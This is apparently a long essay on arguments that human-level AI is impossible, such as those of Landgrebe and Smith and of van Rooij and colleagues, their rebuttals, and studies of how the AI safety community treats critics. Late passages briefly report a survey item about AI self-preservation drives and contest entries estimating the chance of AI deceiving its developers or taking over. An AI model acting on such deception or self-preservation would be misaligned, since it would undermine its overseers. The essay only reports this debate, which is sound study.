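In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter opened by warning of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", and its first footnote cited the stochastic parrots paper. Bender objected that the risks she had written about were the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the environment and public information, never "too powerful AI". She and her co-authors thought talk of powerful digital minds helped companies advertise their products and distracted people from what those companies were already doing.

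Risk writers mostly repeated their answer to Searle, that the danger depends on what a system can do. That answers the claim that models don't really understand what they say, but it would not have answered Bender and Koller's original prediction, because a system that fails whenever its words have to match the world would be much less dangerous. The prediction lost its force because models became more capable, not because risk writers had shown it was irrelevant.

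Samuel Bowman, a language researcher who later joined Anthropic, tried to address both groups in "The Dangers of Underclaiming" (2022). He complained that critics often cited the failures of older, weaker models as evidence of the limits of language models. He argued that exaggerating these limits could leave people unprepared for harm, whether it came soon or much later. Michael also went into AI safety research, so the quarrel was not simply between language researchers and risk writers.

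Researchers who study present harms can also make their case without denying that models are capable. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, list twenty-one concerns about treating AI systems as human. They separate what a system can do from what its users assume about its mind, and recommend judging each ability on its own evidence. They add that a more consistent chatbot might make misplaced trust worse. This position is stronger than calling every model a parrot, because it doesn't weaken as models improve.

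### How the predictions turned out

By late 2026, language models could do far more than the octopus. They gave sensible advice about bears, did research mathematics, and learned unfamiliar games in the ARC tests. They could also answer questions about what was happening in a photograph, an ability Bender and Koller had given as an example of what a model could not learn from text and unlabeled pictures.

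None of this strictly refutes Bender and Koller's argument. Developers now train models on captioned images, human ratings and programs whose results a computer can check, and Bender and Koller had accepted that such data could supply some meaning. Their argument about pure language models may therefore still be true, but it has little bearing on the systems that companies build. Bender has not softened her view of those systems, and told Quanta Magazine that she considered the shift to chatbots "a dead end".

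More recent critics have made predictions that apply to current systems. Like Dreyfus, Ackermann and Emanuilov draw on Heidegger. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), they argue that models relate words only to other words and lack the sense of time, mood and concern that connects human understanding to the world. They therefore expect models to fail at unfamiliar chains of cause and effect. In one of their examples, a man spills coffee on a remote control and later cannot turn on the television. But chatbots could already explain cases like this when the paper appeared. Another example is "The candle melted the plastic cup because it was too close." They think people know at once which object was too close, but closeness is mutual, so either answer fits.

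Ackermann and Emanuilov also argue that a model cannot withhold an answer because it must always continue. It must produce another word, but the next words can be "I don't know." They are right that models still invent facts. They concede that newer models are less likely to accept their example of Aristotle learning from Galileo, but attribute this to added safeguards that only hide the underlying defect. If every success counts as hiding the defect, it is hard to see what result could count against their theory. *What General Intelligence Requires*, which also treats grounding as necessary, avoids this problem by naming a type of test for each of its five predictions and a result that would prove the prediction wrong.

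LeCun's best-known prediction about language models was that their longer answers would be less likely to be correct. If each new token has a chance e of taking an answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, an answer of 500 tokens would be right less than 1 percent of the time. The formula applies only if models can't recover from mistakes. But models now often reach correct answers through much longer chains of reasoning, because they can go back and correct mistakes.

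The critics' view held up better on physical skill. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence released π0.5, a robot model that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. About 98 percent of the examples in its first stage of training came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including other robots and the web, so knowledge from text and pictures seems to help a robot act. But π0.5 still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly while putting things away. These failures fit Moravec's paradox and the embodied critics' view equally well.

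## Recent arguments that human-level AI is mathematically impossible

Bender and Koller claimed only that a machine cannot learn meaning from text alone. Other skeptics of the 2020s argue that it is mathematically impossible to build human-level AI, either by any method or by training on data. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, made the broader claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues made the narrower claim, offering what they described as a formal proof about learning. Neither argument uses Gödel's theorem, unlike those of Lucas and Penrose.

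### Seven properties of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, and that nobody can model such a system well enough to reproduce its behavior on a computer. They think engineers would need such a model to build a machine with human-level intelligence, so they conclude that nobody can build such a machine.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", which follow strict rules that make their behavior almost exactly predictable. In their view, all machines are logic systems, and the solar system is close to one. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven properties that they attribute to complex systems. Such a system evolves, so its elements, and even the kinds of elements it contains, change over time. Different elements interact in different ways, as proteins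 do in a cell, whereas mass and velocity are enough to work out how billiard balls collide. Several basic physical forces act in the system at once. A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium, as food does for an animal. The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.

A complex system is also non-ergodic, which means that its behavior can't be predicted by averaging over its possible states. Suppose a gambler's money grows by half whenever a coin lands heads and shrinks by 40 percent whenever it lands tails. The average gain across many gamblers is 5 percent per toss. But a gambler who keeps playing loses 10 percent with every pair of one head and one tail, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

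The last property is chaos, in which small initial differences grow into large ones. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days.

Landgrebe and Smith say that human intelligence has all seven properties. Simon points out that researchers still disagree about how much chaos there is in a healthy brain. He accepts that most complex systems can't be solved exactly, but doubts that adequate approximations will always be out of reach. The motion of three bodies under mutual gravity has no general exact solution, yet NASA's DART mission hit a small asteroid with a spacecraft.

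Landgrebe and Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine and call it impossible "for a priori reasons of mathematics". In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport, Smith's colleague at Buffalo, looked for a proof of this and found none. Landgrebe and Smith cite Turing's proof that no general method can predict whether a program will stop as an example of mathematical impossibility, but give no comparable proof. They argue that complex systems do not fit "any known type of mathematical model", and rely on the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out types not yet discovered.

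Smith said in the university's press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), that success would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. He added, "We are not holding our breath." He may be right about the size of the advance, but his doubt that mathematicians will achieve it is a prediction, not a proof that human-level AI is impossible.

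### Must engineers model a brain to match it?

The argument also needs the premise that engineers can match human intelligence only by emulating the system that produces it. Rapaport thinks this premise confuses reproducing what a system does with reproducing how it does it. One program can sort a list of names by repeatedly picking out the earliest name, and another by splitting the list in half, sorting each half and merging them. Both produce the same list, and someone who could not work out how the first program operated could still write the second. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin made the same point about birds in 1977: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

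Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that Rapaport was wrong to suppose they had demanded a perfect copy of the brain. They argued that engineers can build a device to meet a requirement only if they have a mathematical model that predicts how the device will behave. They thought nobody could have such a model for anything intelligent, including a parrot that finds food in a way it has never tried before.

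This is a better argument, but its premise is false of neural networks. Developers choose a design, train it and test the result, and they usually can't predict what it will do. Landgrebe and Smith themselves liken the design of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to alchemy, because its designers tried different arrangements until one worked. Dreyfus had used the same comparison to explain why AI would fail, but Landgrebe and Smith rank AlphaFold among the highest achievements of human culture. They also accept that engineers can test a machine without a mathematical model of it, and give the braking of tires as an example.

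Simon distinguishes copying a particular system from making another of the same type. Nobody can predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. An exact copy of someone's brain may therefore be impossible, which would matter to people who hope to live on as software, but a machine could have human-level intelligence without being a copy of anyone.

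Landgrebe and Smith answer that a program whose output resembles that of a complex system is still not a complex system. But they define human-level AI to include any AI that copes with problems about as well as people do, so a program can qualify on its output alone, even if it is not a complex system.

An earlier version of Landgrebe and Smith's case was about complex systems in the world, such as weather and markets, rather than the brain. It held that people can cope with these systems but a computer could not, because it would have to model them adequately. Simon questions what "cope" means here, since people deal with hurricanes partly by using flawed computer models. If flawed models are good enough, a machine can use them too, and if they are not, people don't cope either. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument about complex systems fails but denied that their book makes it.

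Simon also doubts that machines have to be logic systems. In the Game of Life, a computer simulation, simple rules turn each cell of a grid on or off according to the state of its neighbors, and the resulting patterns can be extremely hard to predict. A neural network in training also changes constantly, can get stuck in one of many possible states, and may end up in a quite different one after a tiny change.

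Landgrebe and Smith insist that a machine always remains a logic system, but they also write that a nuclear reactor is a logic system that becomes a complex one when it gets out of control. If that can happen to a reactor, they need to explain why it cannot happen to a neural network, especially since AI risk writers fear machines getting out of control.

Two related arguments have a similar weakness. In "Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized" (2020), the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland built on Dreyfus and argued that computers lack the unspoken knowledge people gain by growing up in a culture and acting in the world. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in "How Organisms Come to Know the World" (2022) that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. An engine block can serve as a paperweight or crack a coconut. They concluded that an algorithm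 cannot discover new uses the way an organism can. But the developers of a neural network do not give it a list of uses, and it can combine what it has learned about hard edges and coconuts even if nobody has thought to combine them before.

### A theorem about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thought may be a form of computation, but deny that anyone could produce it in a realistic amount of time by training a machine on examples of human behavior. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions, and argue that even she would fail.

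Her task is called AI-by-Learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source D, each consisting of a situation s and something a person did in it. Let B be the set of all possible behaviors and Bₛ the behaviors that people might show in situation s. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the chance that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the chance that a random choice would. If there are 100 possible behaviors and people might show 5 of them, a random choice succeeds 5 percent of the time. The extra amount ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink too fast as the problem size n grows. Her method may also fail on most attempts. Proving that nobody can meet requirements this weak is more impressive than proving it for stricter ones.

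According to the theorem, if some method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time, then every problem in the class NP is also in the class BPP (NP ⊆ BPP). Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. BPP contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly using random choices, with a small chance of error. Nearly all experts believe that some problems in NP are not in BPP. If they are right, no polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning exists.

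Van Rooij and colleagues prove this with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples, each pairing a string of bits x with a single bit y. Either some efficient program below a certain length always predicts y correctly from x, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is at least as hard as any in NP.

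Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behavior, and test the short program it returned on 1,000 new examples. If the program got 900 right, a perfect program would almost certainly exist, since otherwise no short program could do so well. If repeated attempts never got much more than 500 right, there would almost certainly be no perfect program. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which experts believe is impossible.

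### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the argument mistakenly changes the meaning of D partway through. D is at first a source of human behavior, but in the proof it can be any source that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns from human behavior may not work on the bit strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, and if it doesn't, Dr. Ingenia cannot use it to solve that problem.

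The appendix to the original paper does require a method that works for any source. Under that requirement the theorem holds, but it applies to a universal learner, which nobody needs. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but impossible in practice to learn from examples. Cryptographers rely on such functions to scramble messages.

Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing human behavior with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify these photographs, but neural networks have done it well since 2012. The proof would apply equally to telling bright images from dark ones, which is obviously easy, so it can't be defended by saying that neural networks succeeded against the odds at an intractable task.

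Van Rooij and colleagues confused the hardest case of a problem with the case at hand. They showed that every learning method fails on some source of data, but they didn't show that human behavior is such a source, as their argument required. They also claimed that the real task must be at least as hard as the one facing Dr. Ingenia, the imaginary engineer in their proof, because they had given her ideal conditions. But they had made her task harder in one respect by requiring her method to work on any data.

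Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. People can follow many procedures with pencil and paper, including encrypting a message with a secret random key. No machine could learn to predict the encrypted message without the key, but neither could another person, so a machine could still behave like a person without being able to do this. Any repair would also need to define human-like behavior precisely and account for learning methods that suit particular kinds of data, as the design of many image-recognition networks suits photographs. As with the no-free-lunch theorem that Chollet cited, a method that fails over all possible data may still succeed on the data that people produce.

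The closest thing to a reply is van Rooij's earlier point that the proof does not allow completely arbitrary data, because a computer must be able to generate the data efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this condition still allows endless data that no human would produce. He published his objection in 2026 in the same journal as the original paper. Van Rooij and Guest still maintain that AI systems cannot realistically have general human abilities.

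*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy 2026) adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that speak, so either the supposedly hard problems are easy after all or evolution succeeded by astronomical luck. This is a good reply to the claim, in the abstract of the paper it criticizes, that creating human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". It is a weaker reply to the claim about learning from examples of human behavior, since evolution had no such examples.

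The definition's low bar is also a problem. If the situation is a piece of text and the behavior is the next word its author wrote, language models already predict the behavior far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as problems get larger, so no single system can refute it, but then it cannot rule out any particular system either.

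A similar argument about mathematics has already been tested in practice. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) discusses the claim that finding proofs is inherently hard because the general problem, which has infinitely many instances, is provably complex. The general problem is still just as hard, but AI systems have proved VP ≠ VNP, the result Aaronson reported in November 2026.

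### The predictions and the record

Landgrebe and Smith made claims specific enough to check. They wrote in 2022 that mastering language was necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and that machines would never do it. According to Rapaport, they thought nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. They expected machines to keep missing puns and to answer cries for help with routine questions.

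Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject and can explain puns. They still make mistakes, including in emergencies, but so do people. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith denied that ChatGPT had changed anything, and even that chatbots could take part in conversations. They argued that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, so no training data could cover them. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce 125 trillion sequences of three tokens, hundreds of times the number of stars in the galaxy. If the argument worked, no model could write a short phrase that was not in its training data. Models can write such phrases because they learn patterns that apply to phrases they have never seen.

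Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that self-driving cars would need reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport objected that human drivers don't have it either, and that the sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities without a mathematical proof of their safety.

In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith argued that ChatGPT could respond only to prompts about things in its training material, whereas general intelligence requires responding to new situations. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 without instructions, and AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. Landgrebe and Smith would probably credit the engineers, as they did with AlphaFold. They may be right, but that would not change what the systems can do.

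Their prediction that no machine will be able to look after young children in a playground still holds. That task requires both physical skill and quick social judgment, and robots are well behind language models. Their forecast that narrow AI would transform people's lives has also held up, though many others made the same forecast.

They can still call every existing system narrow, as they called ChatGPT, on the grounds that its repertoire is large but limited by its training. A system that converses, writes software, proves new theorems and learns new games would then be narrow too. If "narrow" covers such a system, the claim that general AI is impossible no longer identifies anything machines will be unable to do, and it gives little reason not to fear them.

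The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) adds a chapter on the status of physics, but the publisher says the book's "core argument remains the same".

The prediction of van Rooij and colleagues is harder to check. They wrote that any AI systems created in the short run would be "at best decoys". A system could presumably do anything a human can do and still be a decoy, so performance alone may never be evidence against the prediction.

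### Who answered

Academics took Landgrebe and Smith seriously. The journal Cosmos + Taxis published a symposium with contributions from more than eighteen authors, according to the University at Buffalo's *Cosmos+Taxis publishes symposium on the work of Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith*. Janna Hastings introduced it with *In Our Own Image* (2024), which describes their book as "important, dense and far-reaching". Rapaport and Simon contributed, and Landgrebe and Smith replied to the contributors. Fjelland endorsed their case against general AI but argued that computers might rule the world anyway. Simon ended his review with "I am still afraid", although he agreed with them about the limits of the AI systems of 2023.

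AI safety researchers showed much less interest. In 2023 someone asked on LessWrong whether anyone in the community had written a good review or rebuttal of the book. One person warmly recommended the book, especially the part about language, and pointed to a review by the AI researcher Walid Saba, but did not feel qualified to write about it. No detailed rebuttal by an AI safety researcher is known.

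The most substantial response from that community was an amateur's entry in the annual book review contest of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander with many readers who worry about AI risk. The entry, *Your Book Review: Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), was a finalist. The reviewer, who had been looking for the best technical argument against an AI catastrophe, explained the book's argument fairly and added some evidence for it, such as that biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* but still cannot model its behavior. This is good evidence that brains are hard to emulate, but developers built language models without emulating a brain.

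The reviewer was "much less convinced than Landgrebe and Smith would like me to be". It seemed to the reviewer an open question whether computers can produce general intelligence and whether mathematicians could ever fully model complex systems. The reviewer also noted that language models were already doing much of what the book said they could not.

Some Astral Codex Ten commenters raised serious objections. One thought the argument proved too much, because anything mathematically impossible for a computer should be impossible for a human too. Another correctly replied that people can be purely physical without the laws of physics being computable, so the objection fails as stated. A better version is that evolution produced human intelligence without a mathematical model of anything, so intelligence can arise without one. Another commenter asked how much of a neuron's chemistry one would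 have to reproduce to get the desired effect. That question concerns the book's weakest point, since much of what a neuron does keeps the cell alive and may have nothing to do with thinking.

Others dismissed the book. One had decided against reading it after hearing Landgrebe and Smith on a podcast. Another skipped ahead in the same interview, listened briefly and stopped, convinced that they would "ramble on into irrelevance". A third called the review "exactly what I needed to validate that I don't care to read this book".

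Some people answered impossibility arguments with parody. In 2017 Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, several of whom worked on AI risk, wrote "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", which used familiar arguments against machine intelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Gwern Branwen followed it with "On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers" (2024), a satire of about 23,000 words that a language model wrote from his prompt. It gives sixteen categories of arguments that no machine will ever truly solve the puzzle faster than a human. Parody works well against arguments that would also rule out things machines already do, and Guerzhoy used ImageNet to make the same kind of objection. But parody cannot show where a particular proof goes wrong.

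Guerzhoy did it for the learning theorem, and he teaches at the University of Toronto rather than working at an AI safety organization. The closest thing to a response on LessWrong is a general remark in *10 quick takes about AGI*, which denies that complexity theory has practical implications for the limits of AI. This is roughly right as a reply to van Rooij and colleagues, but it is too sweeping, because complexity theory gives good practical reasons to expect that an AI will not break a well-designed cipher by brute force.

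### Was it reasonable not to reply?

Most individual researchers were probably right not to spend their time on the book. It runs to more than 300 pages, and its main premise conflicts with the experience of anyone who has trained a neural network. People had been answering similar claims since Papert replied to Dreyfus, and each new generation of language models made the book's conclusion less plausible. Even a correct proof that human-level AI is impossible would not have removed the dangers of AI that is far better than people at a few things, such as breaking into computer systems.

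The community as a whole is harder to excuse. If Landgrebe and Smith were right, much of its work was unnecessary, and their title directly addressed the fear that motivated that work. Someone on the community's main forum asked for a rebuttal and did not get one. Hearing a few minutes of a podcast can be a reason not to read a book, but it doesn't show that the book is wrong. A rebuttal would not have taken long to write, since Simon's review is only a few pages.

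AI safety researchers may also have missed a use for the argument. The reviewer on Astral Codex Ten suggested that it works better against AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, than against AI itself. People often build complex systems they don't understand, but if the behavior of those systems resists mathematical prediction, formal guarantees of their safety will be hard to get. This does not show that alignment is impossible, because engineers can test a system, restrict what it has access to and prove limited facts about it. But many AI safety researchers would like AI companies to meet Landgrebe and Smith's standard that engineers should be able to predict what a machine will do before they rely on it.

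## Studies of how the AI safety community treats critics

The unanswered request on LessWrong for a rebuttal of Landgrebe and Smith is only one case, and Yudkowsky's long reply to Chollet is a counterexample. Several researchers have studied the AI safety community more broadly, including how it grew, whom its members write papers with, and how much other experts know about its ideas. None of them set out to measure how it treats philosophical skeptics, so their results are only indirect evidence on that question.

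### How the field grew

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, began examining the community in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton. They started with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, which was funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and interviewed people in the field. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), they argue that several overlapping groups have merged into an "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. One of these groups is the effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.

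Ahmed and her colleagues studied web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and decides to work on AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety research on the community's forums, and could do all of this without reading a skeptic.

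In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that most of the people she came across had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, though some came from philosophy and physics. People with technical training are unlikely to have encountered Suchman's anthropology or Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger at university. Ahmed found most of her interviewees earnest, but complained that the field's leading figures never have to discuss what the world would lose if they were wrong.

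Some of the field's funders have paid people to argue that they are wrong, so "never" is too strong. The description of how ideas spread is more convincing, but it covers only one community, so it can't show that AI safety researchers are more closed to criticism than people in other young fields, many of which also have their own meeting places and funders. When somebody posted the paper on LessWrong, it drew three comments. One called the introduction hard to read, one was the poster explaining that they had not written the paper, and one was about formatting.

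Researchers who depend on one funder may hesitate to criticize its assumptions, though nobody has measured how often this happens. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the effects of advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

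### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted how often AI safety researchers work with AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as discrimination. Most ethics researchers are not skeptics about machine intelligence, although Emily Bender belongs to both groups.

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers containing at least one of 216 keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified each paper by counting its keywords from a safety list and an ethics list, and classified each author by their papers. In the network of authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field.

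The method itself produces some of this result, because two people who write a paper together share its keywords, which pushes them toward the same label. Roytburg and Miller also compared the real network with copies that had randomly shuffled labels, and in that comparison the differences were smaller. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent in the shuffled copies. The 1 percent of authors with the most co-authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains between the fields, compared with 53 percent by chance.

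Roytburg and Miller also applied the label "safety" very broadly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) rechecked the papers with that label against a narrower definition, which covers work to protect highly capable systems against misuse, misalignment and loss of control. Only 27.3 percent of the papers met it. Most of the people Roytburg and Miller counted as safety researchers may therefore have little to do with those who worry about an AI catastrophe.

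Silva and Oduro's own survey of 69,290 papers suggests that differences in subject matter, rather than hostility, could explain why the two fields seldom work together. They found that 78 percent of ethics papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 11 percent of safety papers. People who study such different things would rarely write together even if they got along well.

Co-authorship is a poor measure of how people treat their critics. Papert wrote a memo about Dreyfus, but neither man would have considered writing a paper with the other. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, not whether researchers read each other's work.

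### Who knows whose arguments

Risk writers often suspect that people who dismiss AI risk have not read about it. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine learning conference. Of these, 111 responded. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

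Only 21 percent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well or well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it. Respondents who knew the term were less likely to think that others overstate the risk of catastrophe, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion.

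The gap was wider for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew this idea, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The survey doesn't establish this, because people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Field also had each participant read a short passage, in most cases a warning by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and opinions barely changed. A short passage can't teach much, but it might be expected to have some effect if ignorance were the main obstacle. Respondents could also be familiar with an idea without knowing its name. Few knew the term "instrumental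 convergence", but 51 percent agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

No known study measures how well AI safety researchers know the skeptics' arguments. Field tested the safety researchers in the survey sample on machine learning and found them slightly less familiar with it than the other respondents. But the sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program, and the survey had no questions about the frame problem, the Chinese room or symbol grounding.

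None of the nine statements concerned bodies or social settings either. Field based them on 42 interviews with AI experts, using a language model to extract the main objections to AI risk and keeping the most common. Arguments about embodiment may therefore be missing because few of the experts raised them. If so, AI researchers who doubt the risk seldom rely on the philosophers in this history, and a safety researcher could answer most of the doubts colleagues raise without having read Dreyfus.

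### Doubting a method is not doubting machines

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field in March 2025. Twenty-four researchers prepared it and also surveyed a wider group, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reported that 76 percent of the 475 respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence.

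The question was about a method, so this result is weaker support for the skeptics than it looks. A person who answered "very unlikely" might believe that no machine can be intelligent, or might expect somebody to invent a better method within ten years. Chalmers, for example, doubted the methods of 2010 but not the possibility of machine intelligence.

Field's survey shows that many people who doubt current methods are still concerned about the risk. Only 27 percent of respondents agreed that existing kinds of machine learning can produce general intelligence, which Field defined as doing scientific research better than the best human scientists. But 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least half of all respondents therefore agreed with the second statement but not the first.

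Both surveys came before AI systems began to prove famous conjectures, so the same people might answer differently now. The AI safety researcher Teun van der Weij reports in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a series of brief forum posts, that about two thirds of the AAAI respondents were academics and 19 percent worked for companies. He adds that he had not seen anyone else post the survey. One might have expected risk writers to take more interest in it, since it was large and contradicted many of their forecasts.

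### Paying for criticism

Few groups argue with their critics in public as much as the AI safety community does. Anyone can post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and other users often catch mistakes. In one thread, a user claimed that Yudkowsky had expected symbolic AI to succeed until about 2015. Another user cited a 2008 post in which he wrote that such systems would not yield general intelligence, even on "a computer the size of the moon". The first user later added a note admitting they had misremembered important details of past exchanges with Yudkowsky.

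Funders have also offered money to people who could change their minds. In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund announced prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that addressed its basic assumptions about AI. FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, and the fund's staff resigned.

Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023 and received 135 entries. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft lists six winners, who shared $225,000. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that prices in financial markets do not reflect an expectation of transformative AI within thirty years. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to suddenly outpace efforts to control it. David Wheaton estimated a less than 1 percent chance that AI systems will by default deceive their developers about their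 goals. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from the frequency of comparable events, and Michael Cohen argued that systems trained to imitate people are probably safe.

The sixth winner, Alex Bates, examined what happens when people are unsure how large the risk is. If there is a 90 percent chance that the true risk is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 90 percent, the average is about 10 percent, even though the true risk is most likely 1 percent.

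None of the six argued that machines cannot be intelligent, or that intelligence needs a body or a social setting. Pope came closest to one of Chollet's themes by attributing much of humanity's rapid rise to culture, but used this to argue about how AI would develop, not whether it could.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other about the risks of human extinction. Open Philanthropy called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

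These awards are good evidence that a major funder would pay for conclusions it did not hold. Schukraft writes that the judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for something they disagreed with. But the contest asked for "novel considerations", which put arguments from 1965 at a disadvantage. It also asked about the timing of AI and the level of risk, so entrants had to express their disagreement in the funder's terms, much as Agre's colleagues had expected critics to express theirs as a better program. The announcement names only the winners, so it is unclear whether arguments about embodiment lost or nobody submitted any.

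### Who counts as a serious critic

When an interviewer asked Yudkowsky about people who disagreed with him, he replied that the one who held a "coherent technical view" was Paul Christiano. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and has long worked on preventing an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky thus named someone who shared his basic concern but disagreed about how events would unfold and what might help.

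A commenter objected that Chollet had created Keras and ARC and surely had a coherent technical view as well. The commenter also complained that Yudkowsky had mispronounced Chollet's name, though that shows little. When someone pointed out that Yudkowsky had written an essay replying to Chollet, the commenter gave him credit for it but still objected to the remark.

Yudkowsky answered that he had "easily struck down" Chollet's ideas about the no-free-lunch theorem, and that it would be dishonest to present Chollet as his leading opponent. He was right about the theorem, but by then Chollet had accepted the point in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which the commenter recommended in reply. Chollet's evidence about bottlenecks in science had also gone largely unanswered, and refuting his worst argument was not a good reason to ignore it.

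Some of these disputes are about what a critic would have to disprove. In the thread about symbolic AI, a MIRI employee wrote that the choice between symbolic AI and neural networks had never mattered much to the institute's case, which depends on how capable a system is and how precisely people can set its goals. The user who started the argument replied that a forecast of almost certain extinction has to depend on how real systems work. The employee's answer is enough to defend the claim that a very capable system with the wrong goals would be dangerous, but not the forecast, because the chance that a system will have the wrong goals depends partly on how developers build and train it.

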